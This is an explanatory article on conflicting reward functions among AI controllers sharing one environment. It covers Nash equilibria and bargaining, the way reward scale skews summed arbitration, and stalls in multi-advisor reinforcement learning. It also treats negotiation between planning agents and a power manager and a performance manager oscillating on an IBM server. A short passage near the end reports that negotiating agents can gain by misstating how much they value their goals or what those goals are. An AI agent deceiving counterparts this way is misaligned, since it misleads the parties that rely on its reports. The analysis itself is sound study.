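# Goal conflict between AI systems with different reward functions in shared planning tasks

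## What it means for two systems to have conflicting rewards

AI systems have conflicting goals when two or more of them plan for or control the same server, plant, network, grid or river, and no joint plan is best for each by its own measure of success. Each system acts on behalf of an owner, which may be a person or an organisation, and a single owner may well run several systems that work against one another. The consequences range from wasted energy to an impasse, in which the systems block each other and none gets closer to its goal. The study of goal conflict draws on reinforcement learning, which builds systems that improve by trial and error, and on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

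### Rewards, policies and games

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the system's task is to make that number as large as possible. Engineers often reverse the sign and call it a cost, while economists call it utility. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes learning as a loop in which the system observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, then the state changes and the system receives a reward. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes at random with specified probabilities. A plan is a course of action for the system to follow, and here a policy is treated as a plan that covers every state that might come up.

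The quantity to maximise is the return, which is the reward added up over time. If the process never ends, the total may be infinite, so designers choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 18 at every step for ever adds up to 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180. Albrecht and colleagues treat the discount factor as part of the objective rather than a setting of the learning algorithm, so a short-sighted and a far-sighted system have different goals even if their rewards agree at every step. They also note that the whole approach assumes that maximising expected return can in principle express the goal. Anything the owner cares about but the designer left out of the reward has no influence on the policy.

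When several such systems share one environment, the standard model is the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game. System *i* out of *n* looks for the policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$U_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t=(a_{1,t},\dots,a_{n,t}),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step *t*, $a_t$ collects the actions of all the systems, *P* gives the probabilities of the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. Each system's reward depends on the actions of all the systems, as does the next state they share. Conflict can arise because the reward function $R_i$ can differ between systems. If all the $R_i$ are the same function, the game is a common-reward game; if they always add up to zero, it is zero-sum, like chess. In a general-sum game, the rewards can relate in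 any way, so the definition in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows competing objectives without requiring them.

### Two systems in one room

Take a room that sits at 21 degrees when nobody interferes. Two controllers can each push the temperature up or down, by $u_1$ and $u_2$ degrees (negative for cooling), so that the temperature is

$$x = 21 + u_1 + u_2.$$

Their rewards are

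$$R_1 = -(x-18)^2 - u_1^2, \qquad R_2 = -(x-24)^2 - u_2^2.$$

System 1's reward falls as the room temperature moves away from 18 degrees, and system 2's falls as it moves away from 24. Each system's reward also falls with its own effort, which represents electricity use. The room has only one state and requires only one decision, so the discount factor is not needed yet.

Suppose each system simply does the best it can given what the other does. For a fixed $u_2$, system 1's reward is a downward parabola in $u_1$, and its top lies where the derivative is zero:

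$$-2(x-18)-2u_1=0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad u_1=-\frac{3+u_2}{2}.$$

The same step for system 2 gives $u_2=(3-u_1)/2$. The only solution to both equations is $u_1=-3$ and $u_2=3$. System 1 cools by three degrees, system 2 heats by three, and the room stays at 21. Each system loses 9 for the wrong temperature and 9 for effort, 18 in all. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither system can gain by changing only its own plan.

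If both systems are switched off, the room is still at 21 degrees, and each system loses only the 9 for temperature. Half of each system's loss at the equilibrium therefore came from running, which had no net effect on the temperature.

With both systems off, system 1 can cut its loss from 9 to 4.5 by cooling 1.5 degrees, which raises system 2's loss to 20.25. System 2's best reply is to heat by 2.25 degrees, system 1's best reply to that is to cool by 2.625, and they continue towards three degrees of heating against three of cooling. Each step lowers the loss of the system that takes it, given the other's current setting. Game theorists know this pattern from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues use, each player loses 3 if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate, yet defecting is the better reply to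 either choice. They conclude that, in general, finding an equilibrium is not the same as maximising returns.

Repetition can change the outcome, depending on the discount factor γ. Suppose the two systems face the same choice every hour, and each stays off until the other breaches, then returns to three degrees of effort forever. A breach raises a system's reward by 4.5 once but lowers it by 9 in every later hour, so it no longer increases the total discounted reward when γ is at least 1/3. Game theory's folk theorems generalize this result. If the players are far-sighted enough, an equilibrium can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the reward to which the others could hold it down. However, the wasteful equilibrium also remains possible. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains the standard result that discounted Markov games with finitely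 many states and actions always have at least one Nash equilibrium and may have more. Predicting which one a pair of learning systems will find is a separate and harder problem.

### The plans worth arguing about

A joint plan lies on the Pareto frontier if no system can do better without another doing worse. The equilibrium in the room is not on the frontier, since both systems would do better if both were off. At the end of the frontier that is best for system 1, system 2 does all the cooling and brings the room to 18 degrees. System 1 then loses nothing and system 2 loses 45 (36 for temperature, 9 for effort). At the other end, the roles are reversed. In the middle, both systems are off and lose 9 each.

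To find the points between, maximise $R_1 + kR_2$ for some positive weight *k*. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $u_1 = k\,u_2$ and

$$x = 21 + \frac{3(k^2-1)}{k^2+3k+1}.$$

With *k* = 1, the plain sum of the two rewards, the answer is to leave both systems off.

The frontier rules out waste but does not settle who gets what. For that, one needs to know what each side could fall back on. The disagreement point is what each system gets if no agreement comes about, and in the room the obvious candidate is the equilibrium, a reward of −18 for each. The Nash bargaining solution is the joint plan that maximises the product of the gains over that point:

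$$(R_1+18)\,(R_2+18).$$

With both systems off, the gains are 9 and 9, and their product is 81. The frontier plan for *k* = 2 gives gains of about 3.1 and 13.2, and their product is about 41. A lopsided plan scores poorly because a small gain on one side lowers the product.

The product must be of gains, not raw rewards. Albrecht and colleagues define the fairness of a joint policy as the product of the returns, and they warn in a footnote that this definition does not work properly when returns are negative. In the room example, the raw product is 81 with both systems off and 324 at the equilibrium, so a rule that maximised it would select the impasse.

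*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the rule from conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. No other feasible bargain should be better for both sides. If the situation is symmetric, both sides should gain equally. If the parties would choose a plan from a large set, they should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Nash rescaled the two utilities so that the point with the largest product became (1, 1). No feasible point can then have a sum above 2, because the feasible set is convex and the line from (1, 1) to such a point would contain a point with a larger product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric square in which (1, 1) is the only point that is both fair and efficient. By the condition about smaller sets, this point is also the solution to the original problem.

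The rescaling is legitimate because a utility function of this kind has no natural unit. As Nash put it, if *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. Fixing the disagreement point at zero removes *b*. The factor *a* multiplies every product by the same amount, so it cannot change which product is largest.

### Ten times the reward

Suppose the designer of system 2 multiplies its reward by 10, perhaps by counting in cents instead of ten-cent pieces. System 2 on its own behaves as before, because the same plan still has the highest reward. The Nash equilibrium does not change either.

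An arbiter is a component or person with authority to choose between the systems' proposed actions. If an arbiter chooses the joint plan by adding the two rewards, the change of unit has a large effect. The sum is now $R_1 + 10R_2$, and the formula with *k* = 10 gives a temperature of about 23.3 degrees.

| Joint plan | u₁ | u₂ | Temperature | Loss of system 1 | Loss of system 2 (old scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
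| Nash equilibrium | −3 | 3 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Largest sum, before the change | 0 | 0 | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Largest sum, after the change | 2.06 | 0.21 | 23.3 | 32.0 | 0.6 |
| Nash bargaining solution, before and after | 0 | 0 | 21 | 9 | 9 |

Oddly, the table shows that system 1, whose target is only 18 degrees, now does most of the heating. It heats the room by two degrees, ten times the effort of system 2. The sum counts system 2's electricity at ten times the price, so the total is lower when system 1 does the work. System 1 ends up with a loss of 32, compared with 18 if there were no agreement, so its owner would pull out if given the choice. As *k* grows, the temperature approaches 24 and system 1 does practically all of the heating.

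When joint outcomes are ranked by the sum of the rewards, the scale of the rewards determines whose preference prevails. This is appropriate if one owner runs both systems and cares ten times as much about the warm side of the room, because the factor of ten reflects that owner's priorities. The factor has no such meaning if it is an accident of units or if each owner can choose it. In *The Axiom of Consent*, a working paper on multi-agent coordination, Farzulla (2026) makes the related point that raw utilities may have no common unit, and warns that reward scale alone can produce an apparent benefit from coordination in an experiment. The sum is a welfare function, a rule that ranks joint outcomes by combining everyone's rewards. Other welfare functions that compare raw rewards, such as the smallest of them, have the same problem with scale.

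Multiplying system 2's rewards by ten does not change the Nash bargaining solution. System 2's disagreement point moves from −18 to −180 and its reward with both systems off moves from −9 to −90, so its gain is now 90 and the product of the two systems' gains is 810. Every other plan's product also grows tenfold, so the plans keep the same ranking.

This protection applies only when the whole reward is multiplied. If the designer multiplies only the temperature term by 10 and leaves the effort penalty unchanged, system 2 has a different goal and behaves differently even without an arbiter. The equilibrium moves to $u_1=-5.25$ and $u_2=7.5$, and the room temperature moves to 23.25 degrees. Adding a constant to the reward typically leaves equilibrium strategies unchanged, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, and the constant drops out of the gains as long as the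 disagreement point shifts with it.

A more serious difficulty is defining the disagreement point. Nash restricted his 1950 paper to cases in which neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. The room doesn't meet that condition, because each system changes the temperature for both, so it is unclear what "no agreement" means. If it meant that system 1 runs alone, system 1 would lose 4.5 and system 2 would lose 20.25. The bargaining solution calculated from there would put the room at about 19.9 degrees instead of 21. An engineer who chooses what happens when the systems fail to agree therefore partly determines the bargain. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations involving threats.

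Nash also assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, but Albrecht and colleagues note that learning agents typically lack complete knowledge of the game they are playing.

### Real and apparent conflict

Systems that get in each other's way do not necessarily have conflicting goals. They may have the same reward but coordinate poorly. In a small game from Albrecht and colleagues, two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. If both choose at random with equal odds, they average 5, and neither can do better by changing its own policy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. A convention or a message can solve the problem without either agent giving up any reward.

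In an apparent conflict, the rewards do conflict but the owners' aims are compatible, and the opposition comes from missing information or a badly specified reward. Suppose both owners of the room want 21 degrees, but system 1's thermometer reads three degrees too high and system 2's reads three degrees too low. System 1 tries to bring a reading of *x* + 3 to 21, so its reward is $-(x-18)^2-u_1^2$. System 2 tries to bring a reading of *x* − 3 to 21, so its reward is $-(x-24)^2-u_2^2$. These are the same equations as before, so the systems will heat and cool against each other as before, even though the room was already at the temperature both owners wanted. Recalibrating the thermometers would make bargaining over the result unnecessary.

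In a goal conflict between owners, one owner really does want 18 degrees and the other 24. Better sensors will not resolve this, and any plan leaves at least one owner with less than their best outcome. The owners can still find a plan on the Pareto frontier, by bargaining or through an arbiter, but both also need a reason to keep to it.

The reward functions and behaviour can be identical in apparent and real conflict, so diagnosing a case requires asking what the owners want. The opposite mistake is also possible. Farzulla points out that an experimenter may label two agents "opposed" although their objectives do not oppose each other in any state they can reach. For example, if both controllers together cannot heat the room above 15 degrees on a winter day, owners who want 18 and 24 both want more heat and can disagree only about the electricity bill.

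### How a reward specification creates or hides conflict

Designers have considerable freedom over whether agents' rewards conflict. Albrecht and colleagues use a test environment in which agents move around a grid and collect items. If every agent receives +1 whenever anyone collects an item, the agents are a team. If only the agents that took part in the collection receive the +1, they may become rivals for the same item, even though the grid, the items and the agents' abilities are unchanged.

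An error in a reward's scale is the hardest kind to notice, because a system whose reward is ten times too large behaves normally until someone adds its reward to another system's. The room's jump to 23.3 degrees is an example.

Omitting side effects from the reward functions can also worsen conflict. Suppose both designers leave out electricity use and reward only temperature. System 1's best reply is then $u_1=-3-u_2$ and system 2's is $u_2=3-u_1$, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. Each system keeps increasing its effort to cancel the other's and shift the temperature by three more degrees. If the equipment is limited to ten degrees each way, one unit will cool by ten, the other will heat by ten, and the room will be at 21. Under the original reward functions, which include electricity use, each system loses 109. The conflict escalates even though the temperature targets are unchanged,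 because the electricity term had been limiting each system's effort.

A designer may also reward a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the owner's aim. Suppose the owner of system 2 wants people at their desks to stop feeling cold, and the designer rewards a reading of 24 degrees because a thermometer is available. If the real problem is a draught from an open door, system 2 will compete with system 1 over three degrees that nobody needs. A proxy can also hide a conflict. If the designer rewards both systems for keeping the reading anywhere between 17 and 25 degrees, their rewards agree completely apart from the penalty for effort, but one owner is still too cold or the other too hot.

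Finally, a designer may write a hard limit as a preference. Suppose that system 1's room holds medicines that spoil above 22 degrees, and that the designer wrote this requirement as the penalty $-(x-18)^2$, believing that a steep penalty would keep the room cool enough. Under the plain sum it does, but a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. By the formula above, the plan with the largest sum passes 22 degrees once the weight on system 2's reward exceeds about 2.35, well short of the factor of ten. A limit that has to hold however much the other system stands to gain should be a condition that every joint plan must meet before anyone compares totals, rather than part of the reward.

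## Planners trained apart that stop when their scores are added

In the room example, the arbiter added up rewards for a single decision. Planners that act over many steps must instead give the arbiter a forecast of the total reward that would follow from each action. That forecast depends on which later actions the planner expects, but the arbiter will choose those actions. If every planner overestimates its future reward in the same way, the whole system can stop moving, even though one owner wrote all the rewards and would be glad to see any of the goals reached.

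### One task, many planners

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, study a design that splits one owner's task among several learning planners, which they call advisors. Each planner has its own reward function and often sees only part of the state. It learns action values. The action value $Q_j(x_j,a)$ is the discounted reward that planner *j* expects if the system takes action *a* now and then carries on in some specified way, where $x_j$ is the part of the state that planner *j* sees. At every step each planner reports its values for all the available actions. The arbiter multiplies them by fixed weights $w_j$, adds them up and takes the action with the largest total:

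$$Q_\Sigma(x,a)=\sum_j w_j\,Q_j(x_j,a).$$

The main reason to split a task is its size. Pac-Boy, the maze game in which Laroche and colleagues test the design, has about 10²⁸ states, far too many for a table of values. A planner assigned to one piece of fruit only has to track the player's position, which has 76 possibilities. Split values can also be easier to learn. On a 5×5 grid with five pieces of fruit, neural networks trained on only 1,000 example positions learned the split values more easily than the undivided ones, and faster still with a separate output for each fruit. However, when the values were exact, those for the undivided task led to better play.

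### How waiting gets the highest score

The usual way to train such planners is what Laroche and colleagues call egocentric planning. Each planner computes its values as if it would choose every later action itself:

$$Q_j(x_j,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_j+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_j(x'_j,a')\big],$$

where $r_j$ is the planner's immediate reward and $x'_j$ is what it sees at the next step.

Suppose two planners have equal weights. Planner 1 gets $r_1$ if the system reaches goal 1, and planner 2 gets $r_2$ if it reaches goal 2. The system can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or wait, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Going to goal 1 is worth $r_1$ to planner 1 and nothing to planner 2, so the scores for that action add up to $r_1$. The scores for going to goal 2 add up to $r_2$.

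Waiting brings no reward now. But planner 1 values it at $\gamma r_1$, because in its forecast the system goes to goal 1 at the next step. Planner 2 values it at $\gamma r_2$, because in its forecast the system goes to goal 2. The arbiter adds the two and gets $\gamma r_1+\gamma r_2$, a total that no sequence of actions can deliver. Waiting wins if this total is larger than both $r_1$ and $r_2$, that is, if

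$$\gamma>\frac{r_1}{r_1+r_2}\quad\text{and}\quad\gamma>\frac{r_2}{r_1+r_2}.$$

Since waiting leaves the state as it was, the arbiter faces the same totals at the next step and waits again, for ever.

With $r_1=r_2=1$ and γ = 0.9, waiting scores 1.8 and each goal scores 1, so the system waits and collects nothing, although it could have collected 1 immediately. With rewards of 3 and 1, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25 of the total. Both fractions are below 0.9, so the system still stalls at γ = 0.9, where waiting scores 3.6 and the better goal scores 3. At γ = 0.7, waiting scores 2.8, so the system goes to goal 1.

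Unequal rewards make the stall less likely. With rewards of 10 and 1 and γ = 0.9, waiting scores 9.9 and going to goal 1 scores 10, so the system goes to goal 1. An accidental tenfold error in one planner's scale would therefore hide the problem. Adding planners makes the stall more likely, because with *n* equally valuable goals of this kind, waiting scores highest whenever γ exceeds 1/*n*.

The value of the next state to the whole system is the maximum, over actions, of the planners' summed values. Egocentric planning instead adds up each planner's separate maximum. This total is never smaller, and it is larger when no single action is best for every planner. The states the arbiter rates highest may therefore be the ones where the planners disagree most.

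### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state *x* an attractor if

$$\max_a\sum_j w_jQ_j(x_j,a)\;<\;\gamma\sum_j w_j\max_a Q_j(x_j,a).$$

The left side is the highest total that any available action achieves. The right side is the total for losing one turn, computed as if each planner alone chose every action afterwards. A state is provably an attractor exactly when the arbiter would choose to stay there if it could. The system may stay still or wander around a set of such states without ever completing a goal, but it leaves if no action keeps it in the attractor.

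Their navigation example has three pieces of fruit, each two steps away, to the north, east and west, and a wall to the south. A step towards one fruit takes the player further from the other two. With a reward of 1 per fruit, moving north, east or west has a total score of $\gamma+2\gamma^3$, and bumping into the wall has a total of $3\gamma^2$. The wall's total is higher for any γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9 it is 2.43, compared with 2.36 for each of the other moves, so the player walks into the wall indefinitely.

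The rewards here don't conflict, because the player could eat the three fruits one after another. In the previous section's terms, this is an apparent conflict, and the missing information is what the arbiter will do next.

The stall resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and drink. Laroche and colleagues point out that randomness, the usual remedy for the donkey, does not solve the problem here. A random tie-break chooses between equally good actions, but the arbiter's totals rank waiting strictly above the rest. Even forcing a random move may not help. Suppose it takes the player one step north, next to a fruit. At γ = 0.9, eating the fruit scores $1+2\gamma^4$, about 2.31, because the other two fruits would then be four steps away. Stepping back scores $3\gamma^2=2.43$, so the player turns round. A second random step north would collect the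 fruit, but that requires overriding the arbiter twice.

Two conditions rule attractors out. The first is that no action is ever worse for any planner than losing one turn. This can hold in resource scheduling, where each planner is responsible for one job and the worst that can happen to a job is delay. It fails in navigation, since a step away from a goal is worse than standing still. The second covers deterministic tasks in which every action can be undone and no reward is negative. There, a state cannot be an attractor if

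$$\gamma\le\frac{1}{|A|-1},$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions. With four directions of movement the limit is 1/3. Laroche and colleagues relax it to 1/2 for the player actually getting stuck, because one of the four actions has to serve for staying put, as the southward move does in the fruit example. Neither condition makes the system's behaviour optimal. They only ensure that it keeps making progress on something.

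### Three ways to forecast the others

A low discount factor addresses the stopping but not its cause, and it makes the planners short-sighted. The alternative is to change how each planner forecasts later actions. In agnostic planning, each planner assumes that all later actions are equally likely. In empathic planning, each planner assumes that the arbiter will keep choosing the action with the largest total score, and estimates its own reward on that basis.

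The table shows all three methods applied to the two-goal example at γ = 0.9. For the agnostic planner, waiting is followed by a random choice among the three actions, so its value is $\gamma r_j/(3-\gamma)$. For the empathic planners, the arbiter goes to goal 1 next, so waiting is worth $\gamma r_1$ to planner 1 and zero to planner 2.

| Rewards | Best goal | Waiting, egocentric | Waiting, agnostic | Waiting, empathic |
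|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.71 | 2.7 |

Only the egocentric planners wait, but the agnostic forecast has a different flaw. It assumes the system might do anything next, so it overestimates the danger wherever a few wrong moves would be fatal. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which an agnostic planner would avoid because a random walk across it is likely to end in a fall. In general, acting on the agnostic values guarantees only better-than-random behaviour.

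Empathic planning has the strongest theoretical guarantee, because it converges to the optimal policy for the whole task if every planner sees the full state. But this removes the reduction in state size that made splitting the task attractive. A planner that sees only the player and one fruit has to guess what the arbiter will do about the other fruits, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already shown that the forecast matters. Its design also has subagents with separate reward functions and an arbiter that maximises the sum of their action values. The system reaches the global optimum if the subagents learn with Sarsa but falls short if they learn with Q-learning. Q-learning updates each value as if the subagent's own best action will come next, which is the egocentric forecast. Sarsa uses the action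 that the system actually takes next, so each subagent learns the consequences of the arbiter's choices. Laroche and colleagues added an account of how badly the egocentric forecast can fail.

### The Pac-Boy experiment

Pac-Boy moves through an 11×11 maze with 75 places where fruit can appear. Each place has a 50% chance of holding a fruit at the start, so a game begins with 37.5 fruits on average. Eating a fruit adds 1 point, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts subtracts 10. The game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. Laroche and colleagues gave each possible fruit and each ghost its own planner, so about 39.5 planners are active on average when a game begins. They trained each version for 50 rounds of 20,000 steps and tested it on 80 games after every round. Random play averages about −80 points, and the highest possible average is 37.5.

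Egocentric planning with γ = 0.9 produced the predicted impasse. The player went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. It dodged ghosts perfectly but collected little. Its score barely beat that of a simple linear learner, one of the two undivided baselines. The other, a deep Q-network, stayed far from the optimum and sometimes ran into ghosts.

With γ lowered to 0.4, the same egocentric method played almost optimally. Attractors can still exist at this value because it is above 1/3, but the player does not get stuck in them because it is below 1/2. Agnostic planning at γ = 0.9 came closer to the optimum than the deep network but rarely cleared the maze, because it was too cautious about fruit near the ghosts. Empathic planning at γ = 0.9 was also near-optimal after about ten rounds, although Laroche and colleagues noticed it had some trouble with the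 last pieces of fruit. Egocentric planning at 0.4 learned slightly faster and tended to finish about 20 turns sooner.

A low discount factor leaves egocentric planning vulnerable to noisy rewards, so the results above are not enough to recommend it. In a second experiment, Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every planner's reward, and empathic planning outperformed the short-sighted egocentric version even with noise of 100 times the variance. A fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.39 now at γ = 0.9 but less than 0.0003 at γ = 0.4, where even slight noise drowns it out.

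The experiment is good evidence that attractors occur in trained systems as well as in small diagrams. It is weaker evidence for the ranking of the methods, because Pac-Boy is one small game in which walking to the nearest fruit is nearly optimal, and this favours short-sighted planners. Empathic planning converged every time, although it is not guaranteed to, and it might not converge in a task where the planners' partial views leave out more.

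### Adding, voting and bidding

Later work has kept the separate values and looked for other ways to use or combine them. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) assigns a learner to each object in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and combines the learners' values. According to Laroche and colleagues, the Ms. Pac-Man system used the agnostic forecast. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes the architecture's general form, in which each component assumes that the next action will be the one best for itself. It contrasts this with RD², a 2020 method in which every component assumes the action that is best for the sum, as in empathic planning.

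Separate values also help the people in charge of a system. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use them to help diagnose a learning agent's failures and redesign it. *Strategy Masking* (2025) ties some components to particular behaviours and lets a user hide them when the trained agent makes decisions.

In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) measured what happens when the planners' rewards are on different scales. They used a grid world where a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf. A separate module learns each task with Sarsa, and an arbiter adds the modules' values. Multiplying the wolf module's reward by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, made the rabbit's performance settle at a lower score.

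Combining the modules' preferences by vote could remove the effect of the size of their values. But Simpkins and Isbell recount a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) that no rule for combining preferences can meet five conditions at once when there are three or more actions. The rule must work for any set of modules, follow a unanimous preference, be unaffected by irrelevant alternatives, give the same result if a module's values change scale, and not always follow the same single module. The proof applies Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, to the modules inside one agent.

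Simpkins and Isbell give up the last condition. Their arbiter, Arbi-Q, learns from its own reward which module should control the next action. It receives 1 when the rabbit finds food, 0 when the wolf catches it, and 0.5 for any other step. The tenfold change did not reduce its performance, and it learned equally well with Sarsa or Q-learning modules. Arbi-Q never adds the modules' forecasts, so it also avoids the sum that makes waiting look attractive. But somebody has to specify how much food is worth a given risk from the wolf. That is reasonable to ask of a single owner, but if the modules belonged to different owners, they would argue over the arbiter's reward function instead.

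*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) replaces the arbiter's judgement with bids. Each policy proposes an action and a bid, and a penalty on bids, applied either to the winner or to every bidder, discourages bids that overstate how urgent an action is. If auctions are too close together, control switches between policies too often for good results. A low cap on bids makes control almost random, because the bids can't reflect how strongly each policy favours its action.

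### Goals that cannot both come true

The planners discussed so far all served one owner, who could rewrite their rewards. Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied planning agents built by separate designers, in work that includes the 1991 paper *Cooperation and conflict resolution via negotiation* and the 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. Each agent's goal is a set of acceptable final states. In a true conflict, the two agents' sets have no state in common, so better forecasting cannot resolve it.

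Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, illustrate the problem with blocks in numbered slots. An agent loses 1 point each time it picks up a block or puts one down. Agent 1's goal requires a certain block to be in slot 3, while agent 2's requires the same block to be in slot 1. Both goals also require swapping the two blocks stacked in slot 4. Each agent gains 12 points for achieving its complete goal and nothing for part of it. An agent working alone loses 10 points, 8 for reversing the stack and 2 for moving the disputed block. Together they can reverse the stack for a loss of 2 points each, because each can hold one of the blocks.

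If they reach no agreement, nothing moves and both get zero. A coin toss at the start, with the winner doing all the work for its own goal, gives each an expected gain of ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. But they can also reverse the stack together first and toss the coin afterwards. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a semi-cooperative deal. An agent's expected gain from it is

$$q\,(w-c_{\text{after}})-c_{\text{joint}},$$

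where *q* is its chance of winning, *w* is the worth of its goal, $c_{\text{after}}$ is the winner's cost of finishing alone and $c_{\text{joint}}$ is its share of the joint work. Here this comes to ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (Their paper prints 4 for this example, but that figure leaves out the loser's share of the joint work.) An agent with the world to itself would gain only 12 − 10 = 2, so each is better off with its rival around.

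| Worth of each goal | No deal | Toss first, winner works alone | Cooperate, then toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

A negative entry means that both agents would refuse the deal. At a worth of 8, neither agent would gain by pursuing its goal alone, but the semi-cooperative deal is still better than doing nothing, as it is whenever the goal is worth more than 6. With a fair coin, the deal is also better than tossing immediately if each agent's share of the joint work is less than half of what that work saves the winner. Here the share is 2 and the saving is 8. If each agent's share were 5, they should toss first, because the loser's effort is wasted.

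This coin toss works where random tie-breaking failed because its result is binding. The loser stops pursuing its goal, and the agents don't reopen the question at the next step. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep their public commitments, by enforcement if necessary, and that a failed negotiation leaves the world unchanged. If failure instead left two machines moving the same block back and forth, both would keep expending effort, and either toss would look better by comparison.

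Nash's product rule also leads to a fair coin. If the agents toss immediately and agent 1 wins with probability *p*, the product of their gains is $p(1-p)(w_1-c_1)(w_2-c_2)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of working alone. This product is largest at *p* = ½ whatever the values of *w* and *c*, so the rule ignores how much more one agent may have at stake. If winning would gain one agent 10 and the other 2, a fair toss yields an average total of 6, while letting the first agent win yields 10. The agents could share the larger total through side payments, but the model excludes them.

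The agents can do better still if the loser is willing to keep working after the toss. In another example, each agent's goal is to reverse a different stack and leave the other agent's stack unchanged. Each goal is worth 10 and takes 8 units of work for one agent, so an immediate toss gives each agent an expected gain of ½ × (10 − 8) = 1. If both commit to helping whichever side wins, each does 2 units of work, and the expected gain rises to ½ × (10 − 2) − ½ × 2 = 3.

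Agents may prefer a gamble even when they could satisfy both goals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein construct a case in which each goal is worth 26 and the lowest-cost plan for achieving both costs each agent 24 on average, leaving each a certain gain of 2. If the agents instead do only the shared work, at a cost of 4 each, and then toss a coin, the winner completes its goal at a further cost of 10. The winner's net gain is 12 and the loser loses 4, for an average gain of 4. An owner who cares only about expected reward should take the gamble, but one who needs the job done might disagree. The preference appears only when the goals are worth little more than they cost.

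These are worked examples rather than experiments, and they assume that each agent knows the other's goal and how much the other values it. When that information is private, an agent has a reason to lie. In one example, a plan that achieves both goals has a light role that takes 2 units of work and a heavy role that takes 6. If agent 1 values its goal at 3 units and agent 2 values its goal at 6, the product rule gives agent 1 the light role seven times out of eight. An agent that appears to value its goal less therefore does less work. In another example, an agent raises its gain from 4 to 6 by claiming a less demanding goal than its real one, because the other agent's work also achieves the real goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found a mechanism that makes honesty the best policy when only how much each agent values its goal is private, but they found none for private goals.

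## A power manager and a performance manager on one server

Two controllers that serve the same owner have no reason to lie to each other, but they can still work against each other if one lacks information the other has. Kephart, Chan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to have two existing IBM products manage the same server (*Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, 2007).

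### Two products, one processor

The first product, WebSphere Extended Deployment, manages performance. An administrator gives it a target for the average response time of a web application. The product then spreads requests across the available servers and limits how many each server handles at once. The second product manages power. Firmware on the server measures power consumption and adjusts the processor's clock frequency every 64 milliseconds to keep consumption under a cap. If the server needs less power than the cap allows, the processor runs at full speed.

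A single controller for both tasks would avoid any clash between them. Kephart and colleagues rejected that option because data centres typically run separate management products for separate purposes, possibly from different vendors.

Their first test used one blade, a slim server that shares a chassis with others, and kept the number of clients and the 100-watt power cap fixed. Nothing outside the server changed, so the performance manager should have settled on a steady limit. Instead, the processor's load and frequency swung widely for the whole run of nearly three hours.

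### How the oscillation kept going

To set its limit, the performance manager has to estimate how much processor work a request takes. With a single application, the estimate is

$$\alpha=\frac{\rho\,\Omega}{N\lambda},$$

where ρ is the fraction of time the processor is busy, Ω is its clock frequency, *N* is the number of requests in progress and λ is the throughput per request in progress, so that *N*λ is the number of requests completed per second. The new limit is the *N* that should keep the processor busy 90% of the time:

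$$N^*=\frac{0.9\,\Omega}{\alpha\lambda}.$$

The performance manager set Ω to 3000 MHz, the processor's default speed. Under the power cap, the actual speed was usually lower and kept changing.

Suppose a request takes 100 million cycles and the power manager has slowed the processor to 2000 MHz. When fully busy, the server completes 20 requests per second. The performance manager divides 3000 million by 20 and gets 150 million cycles per request, which is 50% too high. It therefore cuts the limit to a level that should produce 0.9 × 3000/150 = 18 requests per second. The server then uses less power, so the power manager raises the frequency, say to 3000 MHz. At that speed the estimate falls back towards the correct 100 million, and the performance manager raises the limit to about 27 requests per second. The extra work pushes power use up to the cap, the power manager slows the processor,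 and the sequence repeats.

The wrong frequency would do no harm in this example if the processor's speed stayed constant. The false figure enters both formulas and cancels out, so 18 requests per second is the right limit at 2000 MHz. The problem arises because the power manager can change the speed many times a second, but the performance manager estimates α from the last five minutes of data, so its limit often suits an earlier speed.

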